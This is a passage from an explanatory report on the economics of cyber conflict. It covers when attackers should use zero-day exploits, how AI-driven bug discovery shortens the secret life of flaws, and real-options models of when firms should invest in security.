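A threshold of 3 gives (2/3 × 4.5) / (0.28 + 2/3 × 0.36) = 3 / 0.52 = 5.77, the highest value in the table. With a lower threshold, the attacker wastes the exploit on small gains, and with a higher one, the attacker waits so long that someone else is likely to find the flaw.

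The same answer follows from treating an unused exploit as a real option, which the attacker should use only when the gain exceeds the option value that use destroys. Use lowers the exploit's chance of surviving the year from *P* to *S*, so it destroys *β*(*P* − *S*)*V* of that value. Here that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the attacker should use the exploit at stakes of 3 but wait at stakes of 2.

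Higher persistence and higher stealth both make an exploit more valuable, but persistence favours patience because it widens the gap between *P* and *S*, while stealth narrows the gap and favours earlier use. If stealth is always half of persistence, the best threshold is 1 when persistence is 0.4 or less, 3 when it is 0.8, and 4 when it is 1. If persistence stays at 0.8 but stealth rises to 0.7, the attacker should use the exploit at any stakes, because using it hardly shortens its life.

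An attacker should also be more patient when stakes are occasionally very large. If the six faces of the die pay 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the other numbers unchanged, the attacker should wait for a payoff of at least 8. It then leaves the exploit unused in half of all years, compared with a third in the original game. A government that keeps exploits for a war has stakes more like these.

An attacker whose stakes never change has no better occasion to wait for. A criminal who sells stolen card details might earn 3.5 a year from an exploit. Using it every year is worth 3.5 / (1 − 0.36) = 5.47. Waiting a year first is worth only 0.72 times that, or 3.94, because the income comes later and the exploit may not survive. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that such an attacker should use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as it works. The patient attacker in the earlier two-period example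 also faced constant stakes, but had reason to wait because its strength grew.

### Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several past attacks, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, so its persistence was probably low. If each exploit had an independent 0.8 chance of surviving the year, the chance of all four surviving would be only about 0.41. Its stealth was high, because it damaged centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts, hid this from the control panel and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because a delay to Iran's nuclear programme was worth most before Iran had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. All three factors favour early use, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

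The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, was not very stealthy. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggest that it was written in haste. Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing by the high stakes, since Iran's leaders presumably wanted to show quickly that they would respond to Stuxnet.

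These explanations are plausible, but they are weak evidence for the model because Axelrod and Iliev knew when each attack had happened before they judged its stakes, stealth and persistence. The Aramco attack had low stealth, which is normally a reason to wait, so it fits the model only if the stakes were high, and the main sign of high stakes is that Iran attacked in a hurry. They suggest that the attackers behind routine Chinese espionage at moderate stakes expected either low persistence or high stealth. They also discuss China's halt to rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010, an economic weapon with high persistence and low stealth. Under the model, China should have saved it for higher stakes. They conclude that China acted too early, not that the model is wrong.

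With so much freedom, almost any attack can be made to fit. A real test would need estimates of stealth, persistence and stakes made before the attack, as well as cases in which an attacker held an exploit and chose not to use it. Governments keep such cases secret.

### A rival model with gains and losses

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the threshold of stakes is an "immeasurable quantity". They argue that every situation looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting. They also point out that tomorrow's stakes usually depend on today's, and that the model does not explicitly include losses after discovery. Their example of such a loss is the diplomatic harm to the United States when Germany learned of the alleged bugging of Chancellor Merkel's phone.

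Their own model replaces stakes with a gain *G* and a loss *L*, which is negative. In its simplest form, both stay the same in every period. If the attacker waits *n* periods before using the weapon, its value is

*V*(*n*) = *β*ⁿ { *P*ⁿ*G* + Σ *β*ᵏ[*S*ᵏ*G* + (1 − *S*ᵏ)*L*] }

where the sum runs over the periods *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on after first use. In each of them, the attacker gains *G* if the weapon has stayed hidden and suffers *L* if it has not. Waiting shrinks the first term and discounts everything else. If using the weapon now has a positive value, any delay therefore lowers it, and if the value is negative, the attacker should never use the weapon. Paulson and Griffin prove this now-or-never rule for constant gains and losses and for ones that decay at a steady rate.

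For Stuxnet, Paulson and Griffin choose a persistence of 0.2, a stealth of 0.8, a gain of 5, a loss of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The expected later gains and losses then cancel out at about 12.9 each, so immediate use is worth 5 and waiting one period is worth 0.9. If the loss were 3, immediate use would be worth about −1.4, and the attacker should not have used the weapon. For Aramco, with a stealth of 0.4, immediate use made sense only if the gain was above roughly 11. Paulson and Griffin infer that Iran may have expected a very large gain, again deducing the motive from the act.

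The fitted values for Stuxnet, stealth of 0.8 and persistence of 0.2, oddly imply that it was four times as likely to survive if used as if left unused. That could be true of a foothold inside a network, which may outlast the flaw that let the attacker in, but Axelrod and Iliev treat stealth as the lower of the two probabilities. The formula also counts later gains and losses in full even if the weapon has stopped working before its first use. Multiplying them by the chance that the weapon survives would not change the now-or-never rule.

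In a second version, the gain moves up or down at random by a fixed step each period. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 such paths over ten periods and recorded the best date on each. With small steps the best date was usually the last one, and with steps ten times as large it was usually near the start. In the Stuxnet case, however, the share of paths on which immediate use was best fell from 100 to about 35 per cent as the steps grew. Paulson and Griffin picked each best date after seeing the whole path. An attacker would need a rule that uses only what is known at the time, as dynamic programming does.

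Paulson and Griffin are right that an attacker should consider what it would lose by being caught. But their model requires forecasts of gains and losses for every future period. They suggest taking these from the consensus of decision-makers, which is no easier to measure than stakes. The two models give different causes for the same attacks, so those attacks cannot be used to tell which model is right.

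### How faster repair changes the attacker's timing

Axelrod and Iliev also conclude that when people put more effort into finding unknown flaws, attackers use the exploits they have sooner. The extra effort makes it more likely that someone will rediscover a given flaw and have it repaired. This lowers persistence and reduces the value of each exploit, but it also lowers the threshold of stakes at which attackers will use one.

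In the die example, suppose that faster discovery cuts persistence from 0.8 to 0.4 and stealth from 0.4 to 0.2. The attacker's best threshold then drops from 3 to 1, so it strikes in the first year whatever the stakes. If the defender loses what the attacker gains, the expected damage in that year rises from 3 to 3.5. But the expected damage over the whole life of the exploit falls from 5.77 to 4.27, so the defender is better off overall.

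Detecting attacks and quickly repairing the flaw afterwards lowers stealth without changing persistence. If persistence stays at 0.8 while stealth falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the threshold rises from 2 to 3, the exploit's value drops from 7.75 to 4.29, and first-year damage falls from 3.33 to 3. A defender worried about provoking early use can therefore start with detection and response. The remaining attacks will tend to come at worse moments, because the attacker saves the exploit for higher stakes.

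A search for flaws is riskiest when attackers know about it in advance. If an attacker learns that a review of the code has a 90 per cent chance of finding its flaw this year, the exploit's persistence, the chance that it will still work next year, is at most 0.1. Saving an exploit that would be worth 5.77 next year is then worth only about 0.5 today. That is less than the lowest roll of the die, so the attacker gains more by using the exploit now, whatever the roll. The same incentive could arise when AI companies give selected organisations early use of a bug-finding model to repair their software.

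Faster discovery also weakens the case for stockpiling, because it lowers Hausken and Welburn's appreciation factor. But if defenders remove so many flaws that new ones become hard to find, future exploits will cost more, which gives an attacker a reason to stockpile exploits while they are still cheap.

Whether flaws become scarce depends on how fast programmers add new ones. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the unknown flaws in a system as a pool that new code, upgrades and mistakes keep refilling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers add 100 flaws a year and each stays unknown for 6.9 years on average, so the pool holds about 690. If searching becomes five times as fast, discoveries jump at first, then return to 100 a year as the pool shrinks to about 138. Each flaw then stays unknown for about 1.4 years on average. If programmers repair flaws as soon as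 they are found, yearly persistence, the chance that a flaw is still usable a year later, falls from about 0.87 to 0.48. Attackers could still find new flaws to exploit, but their stockpiled exploits would stop working sooner.

### How AI has changed the life of secret flaws

Before AI tools became good at finding flaws, persistence was high. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers were independently rediscovered within three years. Hall and Rowe describe a study by Ablon and Bogart of 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no longer than a year and a half. If exploits are lost at a steady rate, the average implies a yearly persistence of 0.87, and the loss of a quarter within a year and a half implies 0.83.

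Years without discovery are no longer good evidence that a flaw is hard to find. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Anthropic's model Mythos found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The model found it and several dozen other problems in two days, using about $20,000 of computing power.

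Independent teams with similar tools can also find the same flaw at nearly the same time. In August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to take over web servers that run PHP, a programming language behind most websites. OpenAI found the same underlying cause independently, and the security firm Wiz reported its own findings less than two weeks after Calif, according to Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026). PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years without recognising its danger, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). An attacker who had been saving an exploit for the flaw would have lost its secrecy within one month because several teams found the same problem.

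AI still misses many flaws. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) had seven models search the core of Windows. They found 70 distinct defects, but only 16 were found by more than one model. The search caught 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft repaired over the following nine months, so an attacker with an exploit for one of the 228 had about a three-in-four chance that the search would miss it. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten small or cheap models the files containing flaws that AI had already discovered. With added context, 21 of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Repeating scans and combining models found more, but this task was easier than searching a whole program.

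Flaws therefore vary widely around the average in how long they persist. An attacker can run the same public models on its own stock, use the exploits for flaws that the models find easily, and keep the rest. If attackers do this, AI bug-finding would lead them to use the easily found exploits sooner and leave them with a stock of flaws that defenders' tools are likely to miss.

Secrecy can also fail between discovery and repair. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before a repair was public. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) reported that Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before their planned disclosure. Nobody has established whether the attacker learned of the flaws through a leak or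 found them independently.

Finding a flaw makes an exploit useless only once users install the fix, and progress in getting fixes to users has been uneven. The review *SoK* (2026) examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to software makers. The median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team was faster with reports that named an AI system as the finder, fixing the flaws in a median of 16 to 26 days. Installation also varies by country, so the same exploit can remain more useful against one country than another. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* reports that a week after the PHP disclosure, over a quarter of exposed services in the United States had installed the fix, compared with only 4 per cent in China.

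Attackers seem to be using more zero-day exploits. Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, below the record of 100 in 2023, according to ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026). In 2026 the average rose from 8 a month to 11, according to Google data up to August reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would pass the 2023 record. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled to 10,740.

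Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts such a rise when persistence falls, but cheaper exploits would also produce one, even if attackers were as patient as before. Spyware vendors topped Google's list of zero-day users in 2025, and firms with a steady demand for access already had little reason to wait. Google's researchers also think that most of the overall growth in exploitation comes from flaws that are already public, which AI helps attackers turn into working exploits. However, The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported in July that the American government's catalogue of exploited flaws had not recorded a rise that year.

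Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using before disclosure rose from 31 per cent to 73 per cent in five years. The figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks how soon attackers exploit flaws. Part of the increase may come from the method, because the data include only flaws with a known exploit. Attackers have had less time to start exploiting recently disclosed flaws, so flaws exploited before disclosure make up too much of the latest figure.

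At least one attacker appears to have lost an exploit by waiting. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack.

AI also affects whether to build a stock of exploits, because it makes future exploits cheaper and current ones less durable. Under Hausken and Welburn's rule, both changes are reasons against storing exploits. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the coming surge of flaws found by AI requires the United States to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive use. A government may still want to keep a few flaws that AI tools fail to find, because an exploit meant for a rare crisis must be ready when it comes.

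## When a firm should wait before buying security

A firm with an unspent security budget holds a real option, much like an attacker with an unused exploit. One line of economic models extends Gordon and Loeb's calculation of how much a firm should spend to cover when it should buy.

### How much to spend at a given moment

Gordon and Loeb use two families of breach function. In the first, spending *z* lowers the probability that an attempted breach succeeds from *v* to

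*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*az* + 1)ᵏ

where *a* and *k* measure how productive the spending is. In the second,

*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v*ᵃᶻ⁺¹

so spending achieves little when *v* is close to 1. Both families give the limit of about 37 per cent of the expected loss (1/*e*), but they differ on what to protect. Under the first, the firm spends more on information that is more vulnerable. Under the second, it should spend nothing on information that is either very safe or very exposed. If *L* is $400,000 and *a* is 0.00001, only vulnerabilities between about 0.1 and 0.7 justify any spending. For example, news that a firm is trying to sell a business unit can leak from so many places that monitoring everyone who knows would cost too much.

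The best amount to spend is often well below the limit. In the first family with *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.00001, spending $100,000 halves the chance of a breach and spending $300,000 cuts it to a quarter. The best amount is then never more than 25 per cent of the expected loss. If the expected loss is $200,000, the firm should spend about $41,400. This avoids $58,600 of expected losses, for a net gain of about $17,200.

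Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because a decision-maker facing such a loss would consider more than the average loss. Most later models still focus on average losses, although the case for waiting is weakest when a loss could be catastrophic.

### Holding back part of the budget

In 2003, Gordon, Loeb and their colleague William Lucyshyn argued that it can be rational for a firm to spend part of its security budget at once and hold back the rest until breaches occur. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, explained the reasoning to a subcommittee of the US Congress. Firms struggle to estimate what security will save them, because the largest costs of a breach are legal liabilities and customers who quietly leave. A firm with good security also has few breaches to learn from. Waiting eases part of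 this problem, since a firm learns from a breach that the threat is real and which weakness matters.

Chronopoulos and colleagues object that the 2003 proposal has no formal model behind it, so it cannot yield a best policy. It also relies on the first incident not being a catastrophe. A simple calculation shows how costly that incident can be before waiting becomes a mistake. Suppose that a protection costs *K* and stops all breaches. With probability *p*, the firm faces an attacker who will keep breaching it until it buys. Buying now costs *K* for certain. Waiting costs *B* for the first breach and then *K* for the protection, but only with probability *p*. If we ignore discounting, waiting is better when

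*p*(*B* + *K*) < *K*, or *B* < *K*(1 − *p*)/*p*

A firm with a one-in-four chance of facing such an attacker can reasonably wait if a first breach would cost up to three times the price of protection. If the chance is three in four, the breach must cost less than a third of that price for waiting to make sense. Likely targets therefore have little reason to wait for a breach before buying protection.

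If firms follow this advice, their security spending should rise sharply after a breach. But this would not show that waiting was wise, because a firm that had neglected its security would also spend more after a breach.

Firms can also learn from one another's breaches. In a 2015 article, Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou argue that firms that share information are less prone to delay important investments, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission cited the article in support of its rule on disclosing security incidents. Cai and Zhao (2023), in *Information sharing and deferral option in cybersecurity*, find that sharing makes a firm more likely to defer investing if the information suggests a low benefit, and less likely if it suggests a high one.

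### The threshold for buying

In the calculation above, the firm gets its news all at once, from a breach. Its estimate of future losses may instead change a little every day. Real-options models usually assume that such a quantity follows geometric Brownian motion, in which percentage changes are random and independent of past changes. The drift *μ* is the quantity's average growth rate, and the volatility *σ* measures how much its yearly changes vary.

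Let *V* be the present value of the losses that protection would avoid if the firm bought it today, and let *I* be the price. The firm discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, which must be greater than *μ*, because otherwise waiting would always look better than buying. The firm chooses a level *X* and buys when *V* first reaches it. Its net gain is then *X* − *I*, discounted over a wait of uncertain length.

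To find the average discount, let *b* be the number above 1 for which *V*ᵇ grows at an average rate of exactly *r*. It solves the equation

½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + *μb* − *r* = 0

which gives

*b* = ½ − *μ*/*σ*² + √[(½ − *μ*/*σ*²)² + 2*r*/*σ*²]

Discounting at *r* cancels the average growth of *V*ᵇ. One dollar received when *V* reaches *X* is therefore worth (*V*/*X*)ᵇ dollars today, and the option to buy protection is worth

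(*V*/*X*)ᵇ (*X* − *I*)

A higher *X* means a larger gain but a longer wait. The best *X* is the one at which the derivative of this value is zero, so that *b*(*X* − *I*) = *X*, or

*X* = *b*/(*b* − 1) × *I*

This *X* is the investment threshold, the level of expected benefit at which investing at once is better than waiting. With no drift, a discount rate of 5 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, *b* is about 2.16, so the firm should wait until the protection is expected to avoid losses worth 1.86 times its price. At 40 per cent volatility, *b* is about 1.44 and the multiple rises to 3.30. Higher volatility favours waiting because a firm that waits can still buy if its expected losses rise, and keeps its money if they fall.

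The answer depends heavily on volatility, which is hard to estimate for losses that have not happened. Herath and Herath (2008), in *Investments in Information Security*, applied a real-options model to actual data on e-mail and spam, but much of this literature uses hypothetical numbers. The formula also assumes that the threat changes smoothly and that protection works as soon as the firm buys it. If the threat can jump, or the protection takes a long time to put in place, a firm that waits for the threshold may buy too late.

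### Choosing the amount and the date together

Tatsumi and Goto's *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (2010) extends Gordon and Loeb's model so that the firm chooses when to invest as well as how much. They find that a firm should invest later and spend more if the threat tends to grow, and invest immediately and spend less if it tends to shrink.

It may seem odd that a growing threat is a reason to delay. The breach function from the earlier example, in which $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, helps to explain it. Let *m* be the multiple *b*/(*b* − 1). A firm that can buy only once should do so when the present value of its expected losses reaches *m*²/*a*, and should then spend (*m* − 1)/*a*. With 20 per cent volatility and a discount rate of 5 per cent, this gives:

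| Trend in the threat | Multiple *m* | Yearly expected loss at which to buy | Amount to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 2 per cent a year | 1.53 | $16,500 | $53,000 |
| No trend | 1.86 | $17,400 | $86,000 |
| Grows by 2 per cent a year | 2.72 | $22,200 | $172,000 |

A firm facing a growing threat will eventually want a lot of protection. If it can buy only once, it does better to wait and buy a lot than to buy a little now. Waiting here means buying at a higher level of loss, which the firm may still reach sooner because the threat is growing.

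Gordon and Loeb's ceiling still holds at the moment of purchase. With no trend, the firm spends $86,000 when its expected losses have a present value of $347,000, which is just under 25 per cent. But their rule can lead a firm to buy too soon. If the expected losses have a present value of $200,000, spending $41,400 at once yields the net gain of $17,200 calculated earlier, while the option to invest later is worth about $22,700.

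Tatsumi and Goto also find that more efficient protection leads firms to invest earlier and spend less. In the example, doubling *a* halves both the loss at which the firm buys and the amount it spends.

Much of the delay comes from allowing only one purchase, so a firm has less reason to wait if it can expand its protection in stages. Goto and Tatsumi (2012), in *The Theory of Optimal Investment in Information Security and Adjustment Costs*, let a firm invest repeatedly and find that it starts earlier and invests more. The firm waits longer between purchases if changing its level of protection is costly or the threat is volatile, and less time if it is more vulnerable. In the example with no trend, a firm that could add protection one dollar at a time would start when its expected losses were worth about $186,000, rather than $347,000.

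### Sunk costs and irreversible harm

In the threshold formula, the benefit must exceed the price by a wide margin because the firm cannot get its money back. The main objection to wait-and-see security is that the firm may also be unable to undo the harm it suffers while waiting. Buying protection next year, for example, will not make a published secret confidential again.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made a similar argument about the environment in 1974. A society can develop a natural site later if it preserves it now, but it may never be able to restore a site it has developed. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to preserve the site for now. Robert Pindyck later studied two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. Spending on pollution control that cannot be recovered is a reason to wait, while lasting environmental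 damage is a reason to act early.

The protection in the first worked example can show which effect is stronger. It cost 60, the threat had a one-half chance of being real, a year's wait revealed the answer, and the discount factor was 0.9. Waiting saved 33 on the price. Let *M* be the later losses that the protection avoids if the threat is real, which were 150 in that example. Now suppose that a real attacker has a probability *q* of doing permanent damage in the first year, after which the firm loses *M* whatever it buys. As before, *D* is the ordinary loss that buying today would avoid in the first year. The firm should buy at once if

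*D* + 0.45*q*(*M* − 60) > 33

Unlike in the original example, the severity of the later loss now matters, because buying a year later may no longer prevent it.

The result also depends on how much of the price is really sunk. Gordon and Loeb note that firms can dismiss security staff and sell equipment. If the firm could recover half of the price on learning that there was no threat, waiting would save only 19.5. If it could recover the full price, waiting would save 6. With *D* at zero, the firm should buy at once if the chance of permanent damage in the first year, given a real threat, is above these levels:

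| Later loss at stake | Price fully sunk | Half recoverable | Fully recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 81% | 48% | 15% |
| 1,500 | 5.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| 15,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Sunk cost is the stronger effect when the possible loss is only a few times the price of the security and permanent damage is unlikely. When the loss is hundreds of times the price, even a small chance of permanent damage justifies buying early.

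Irreversible harm changes the continuous-time threshold in a similar way. A yearly chance of permanent damage acts like an increase in the discount rate, because the damage would end the option to protect the asset later. With no drift and 20 per cent volatility, a 5 per cent yearly chance lowers the multiple from 1.86 to 1.56. The multiple stays above 1, so irreversibility does not justify protection that costs more than it saves. But *V* must then include the full value of everything the protection preserves.

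### When a better control may arrive

The threshold formula assumes that the product stays the same, but waiting may also bring a better one. Chronopoulos and colleagues model a firm that does not know when a new security control will become available. The chance of its arrival in any short period is constant, regardless of past events. The firm runs a project that earns a steady income, while the cost of attacks follows geometric Brownian motion. The firm can shut the project down if attacks become too costly, and if a control arrives, the firm can install it and reopen the project.

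If no control will ever arrive, shutting down is final, so the firm tolerates high attack costs for a while in case they fall. In the paper's numerical example, a firm using an ordinary cost-benefit test would close the project when attack costs reach 27. The multiple *b*/(*b* − 1), which also applies to buying, raises that closing point to 36 at 10 per cent volatility and to 45 at 20 per cent. If a control may arrive, the firm closes at lower attack costs because it may be able to reopen later.

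This result is about when a firm should suspend operations, which many firms cannot do. In the model, the control also raises the project's income rather than directly reducing losses from attacks. So the result does not show whether a firm that must keep running should buy today's control or wait for a better one.

A simpler calculation can answer that question. Suppose that the firm will switch to the better control as soon as it arrives, and that arrivals happen at an average rate of *λ* per year. Today's control is useful only until then. If it avoids losses of *A* a year, it is worth *A*/(*r* + *λ*), and the firm should buy it if this is more than the price. For a price of 100 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the results are:

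| Average wait for a better control | Yearly avoided loss needed to justify buying today's |
|---|---|
| It never arrives | 5 |
| Five years | 25 |
| Two years | 55 |
| One year | 105 |

Fast progress is a good reason to skip a generation of products if the losses are modest. But a control that pays for itself within a few months is worth buying even if a better one is likely within a year.

### Clustered attacks and ageing protection

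Attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a flaw that many systems share. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, study a firm that faces such bursts and can change its rate of spending at any time in response. In their main case, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack raises the rate by 9, and half of this increase fades in about 17 days. The firm suffers around 60 attacks a year on average. Without new spending, 65 per cent of them succeed at an average cost of $10,000 each, so the expected loss is about $390,000 a year.

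Protection in this model loses about 18 per cent of its value over a year. Spending very fast costs extra, so the firm has a reason to spread its purchases out. Using dynamic programming, Callegaro and colleagues find that the firm does best to spend whenever another dollar of protection is worth more than a dollar, and to spend faster the bigger the difference. In the main case the firm has no reason to wait at the start, because it expects to lose $390,000 a year and the first $10,000 of protection would halve the chance that an attack succeeds.

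The adaptive policy raises the net benefit, compared with the best constant rate of spending, by 15 per cent for a firm that starts with almost no added protection and by 2.6 per cent for one that starts with $20,000 worth. But a constant rate is a weak benchmark, because it does not let the firm spend more early in the year, when protection has longer to pay off.

Callegaro and colleagues also tested plans that vary over the year but are fixed in advance. For a firm that starts with no added protection, the adaptive policy beats a fixed plan by 0.04 to 0.6 per cent if the plan uses the correct average attack rate. The advantage rises to 7.6 to 11.4 per cent if the plan assumes 27 attacks a year and ignores the extra attacks that come in clusters. Most of the benefit therefore comes from estimating the average attack rate correctly and spending early, and very little comes from reacting to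 each burst.

The benefit of reacting may be larger in practice than in the model, where the firm cares only about its average loss and a breach costs the same during a burst as at any other time. A fast response would be worth more if several breaches in quick succession could overwhelm a firm's staff or bankrupt it.

Callegaro and colleagues also conclude that clustering justifies higher spending. They compare their main case with one in which the effect of each attack fades more than three times as fast. But this change also halves the long-run number of attacks, from about 67 to 33 a year, so the comparison does not separate the effect of clustering from the effect of more attacks.

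The paper's result on ageing is clearer. Investing brings less benefit, and the best rate of spending is lower, when protection keeps only 37 per cent of its value after a year than when it never ages.

### When the attacker can move first

Unlike these models, the one in Goto and Tatsumi's *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle* (2016) lets the attacker choose when to act. The defender can invest to reduce its vulnerability, and the attacker can invest in tools that increase its gain. A randomly changing number, called the trigger, represents events that make an attack more threatening to the defender and more promising to the attacker. Each side would like to invest when the trigger reaches its own preferred level. But a side whose opponent might invest first may have to invest earlier, as soon as investing first becomes better than investing second.

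In their base case, the defender's vulnerability is 0.5. The attacker has no incentive to go first, so the defender can wait for its preferred level of about 20. The outcome changes when the defender is more vulnerable:

| Vulnerability | Who moves first | Trigger level at which they move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Defender | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | Defender | 20.0 |
| 0.7 | Attacker | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | Attacker | 11.1 |

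At a vulnerability of 0.7, the attacker moves early because the defender would otherwise be ready to invest at a trigger level of 9.5. At 0.9, the defender would not try to go first until 28.4, so the attacker can wait for its own preferred level. The most exposed firm is the slowest to protect itself because Goto and Tatsumi use the second of Gordon and Loeb's breach functions, which makes very exposed systems expensive to protect.

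The attacker also goes first when the information is very valuable or the attacker's tools are efficient. In the base case, doubling the tools' efficiency is enough. Volatility, usually the most important number in a real-options model, does not change who goes first in these calculations, but it does change how long the defender waits. Raising it from 10 to 50 per cent moves the defender's preferred level from about 12 to 73. The defender can wait this long only because the attacker has no incentive to go first. If a more attractive target waited out the uncertainty, it could be attacked before it had invested.

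Goto and Tatsumi point out that defenders often invest first only because the attacker is not interested in a small gain, so some of this early protection may be unnecessary. Their results come from a few sets of invented numbers. They also assume that neither side knows what tools the other has installed, but real attackers often probe a system before investing in an attack.

### Why half measures can fail

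In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra examine how much a defender should spend when the attacker responds to the level of protection. Their model leaves out timing, but it affects the case for holding back part of a budget. The attacker can make any number of attempts, each at a cost *c*, and gains *G* if at least one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the attacker does not attack when *s* is at or below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*). Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering *s* to this threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

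In one example, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and gains the attacker the same amount, while each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The attacker gives up if its chance of success per attempt is below about 9.5 per cent. A defender with an initial vulnerability of 0.5 should spend about $23,900 to reach that level. The cost of deterrence rises steeply with initial vulnerability. At just under 0.8, the defender should still pay about $94,000 for full deterrence, compared with about $26,000 under Gordon and Loeb's rule for a single attempt. Above about 0.8, it should spend nothing.

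Intermediate spending can be the worst choice because it may provoke more attempts. With a vulnerability of 0.8, the attacker makes about 1.7 attempts on average and has a 94 per cent chance of getting in. If the defender spends about $54,000, the chance of success per attempt falls to 24 per cent, but the attacker responds by making 3.7 attempts, so its overall chance falls only to 63 per cent. The defender has then spent about $54,000 to reduce its expected loss by about $31,000.

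A defender can also easily misjudge what full deterrence requires. If the attacker actually stood to gain $200,000, a defender that had stopped at 9.5 per cent would face a 50 per cent chance of a breach. A defender unsure of the attacker's motives would need a margin of safety, which raises the price further.

A wait-and-see budget could leave a firm in this middle range, with enough protection to make an attacker try more times but not enough to make the attacker give up. The 2003 advice therefore suits a firm facing random or indiscriminate attacks better than one facing a determined attacker. Against a determined attacker, the money held back might have prevented the first breach.

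## Reacting to attacks and renewing protection

Protection can involve a series of spending decisions. If a defender does not know which of many weaknesses an attacker will use, holding money back until the first breach can make sense, even against a determined attacker. A defender may also have to pay for the same protection repeatedly, because an attacker who gets in can stay hidden.

### Leaving some weaknesses open

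Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces many threats and can block each one with a separate defence. They call the model the iterated weakest link. The defender knows the price of every defence but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker. Every round has the same steps:

1. The defender chooses which threats to block.
2. The attacker, who knows the true cost of every attack, finds the cheapest one that is still open.
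3. The attacker carries it out if it is profitable, and otherwise does nothing.
4. The defender sees which attack succeeded and can block it in the next round.

British bank card fraud followed this pattern. Chip cards and PINs reduced fraud in shops, as banks had expected. But criminals switched to foreign cash machines with weaker protection and to purchases made without the card, and they did so faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began to introduce card readers that check the PIN for online transactions.

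In Böhme and Moore's numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million, each successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 threats. The defender expects the easiest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each subsequent one to cost $1,000 more. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, 11 of the attacks at least break even. A defender who is sure of these figures therefore buys 11 defences and suffers no attacks.

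Under uncertainty, the true cost of each attack varies around the expected one. The best policy then depends on whether the defender can buy only once or can add defences after each round:

| Standard deviation of attack costs | Defences if the defender buys once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if it can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
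| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can buy only once buys one extra defence as a margin of safety when uncertainty is slight. When uncertainty is greater, defending costs more than it saves. With a standard deviation of $4,000, even 16 defences would leave about a 15 per cent chance that one of the other nine attacks is profitable. The returns that Böhme and Moore report imply that defences at this scale cost at least $1,500 each per round on average. Spending and expected losses would then total about $27,600, compared with $25,000 for doing nothing.

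A defender who can react starts with fewer defences and adds others when attacks show that it needs them. With a standard deviation of $1,000, it suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending rises from 31 to 53 per cent. These returns imply that it spends about $15,400 a round instead of $18,600, while its losses from attacks rise by only about $900. With a standard deviation of $4,000, defence is not worthwhile for a defender who cannot react, but it returns 35 per cent for one who can.

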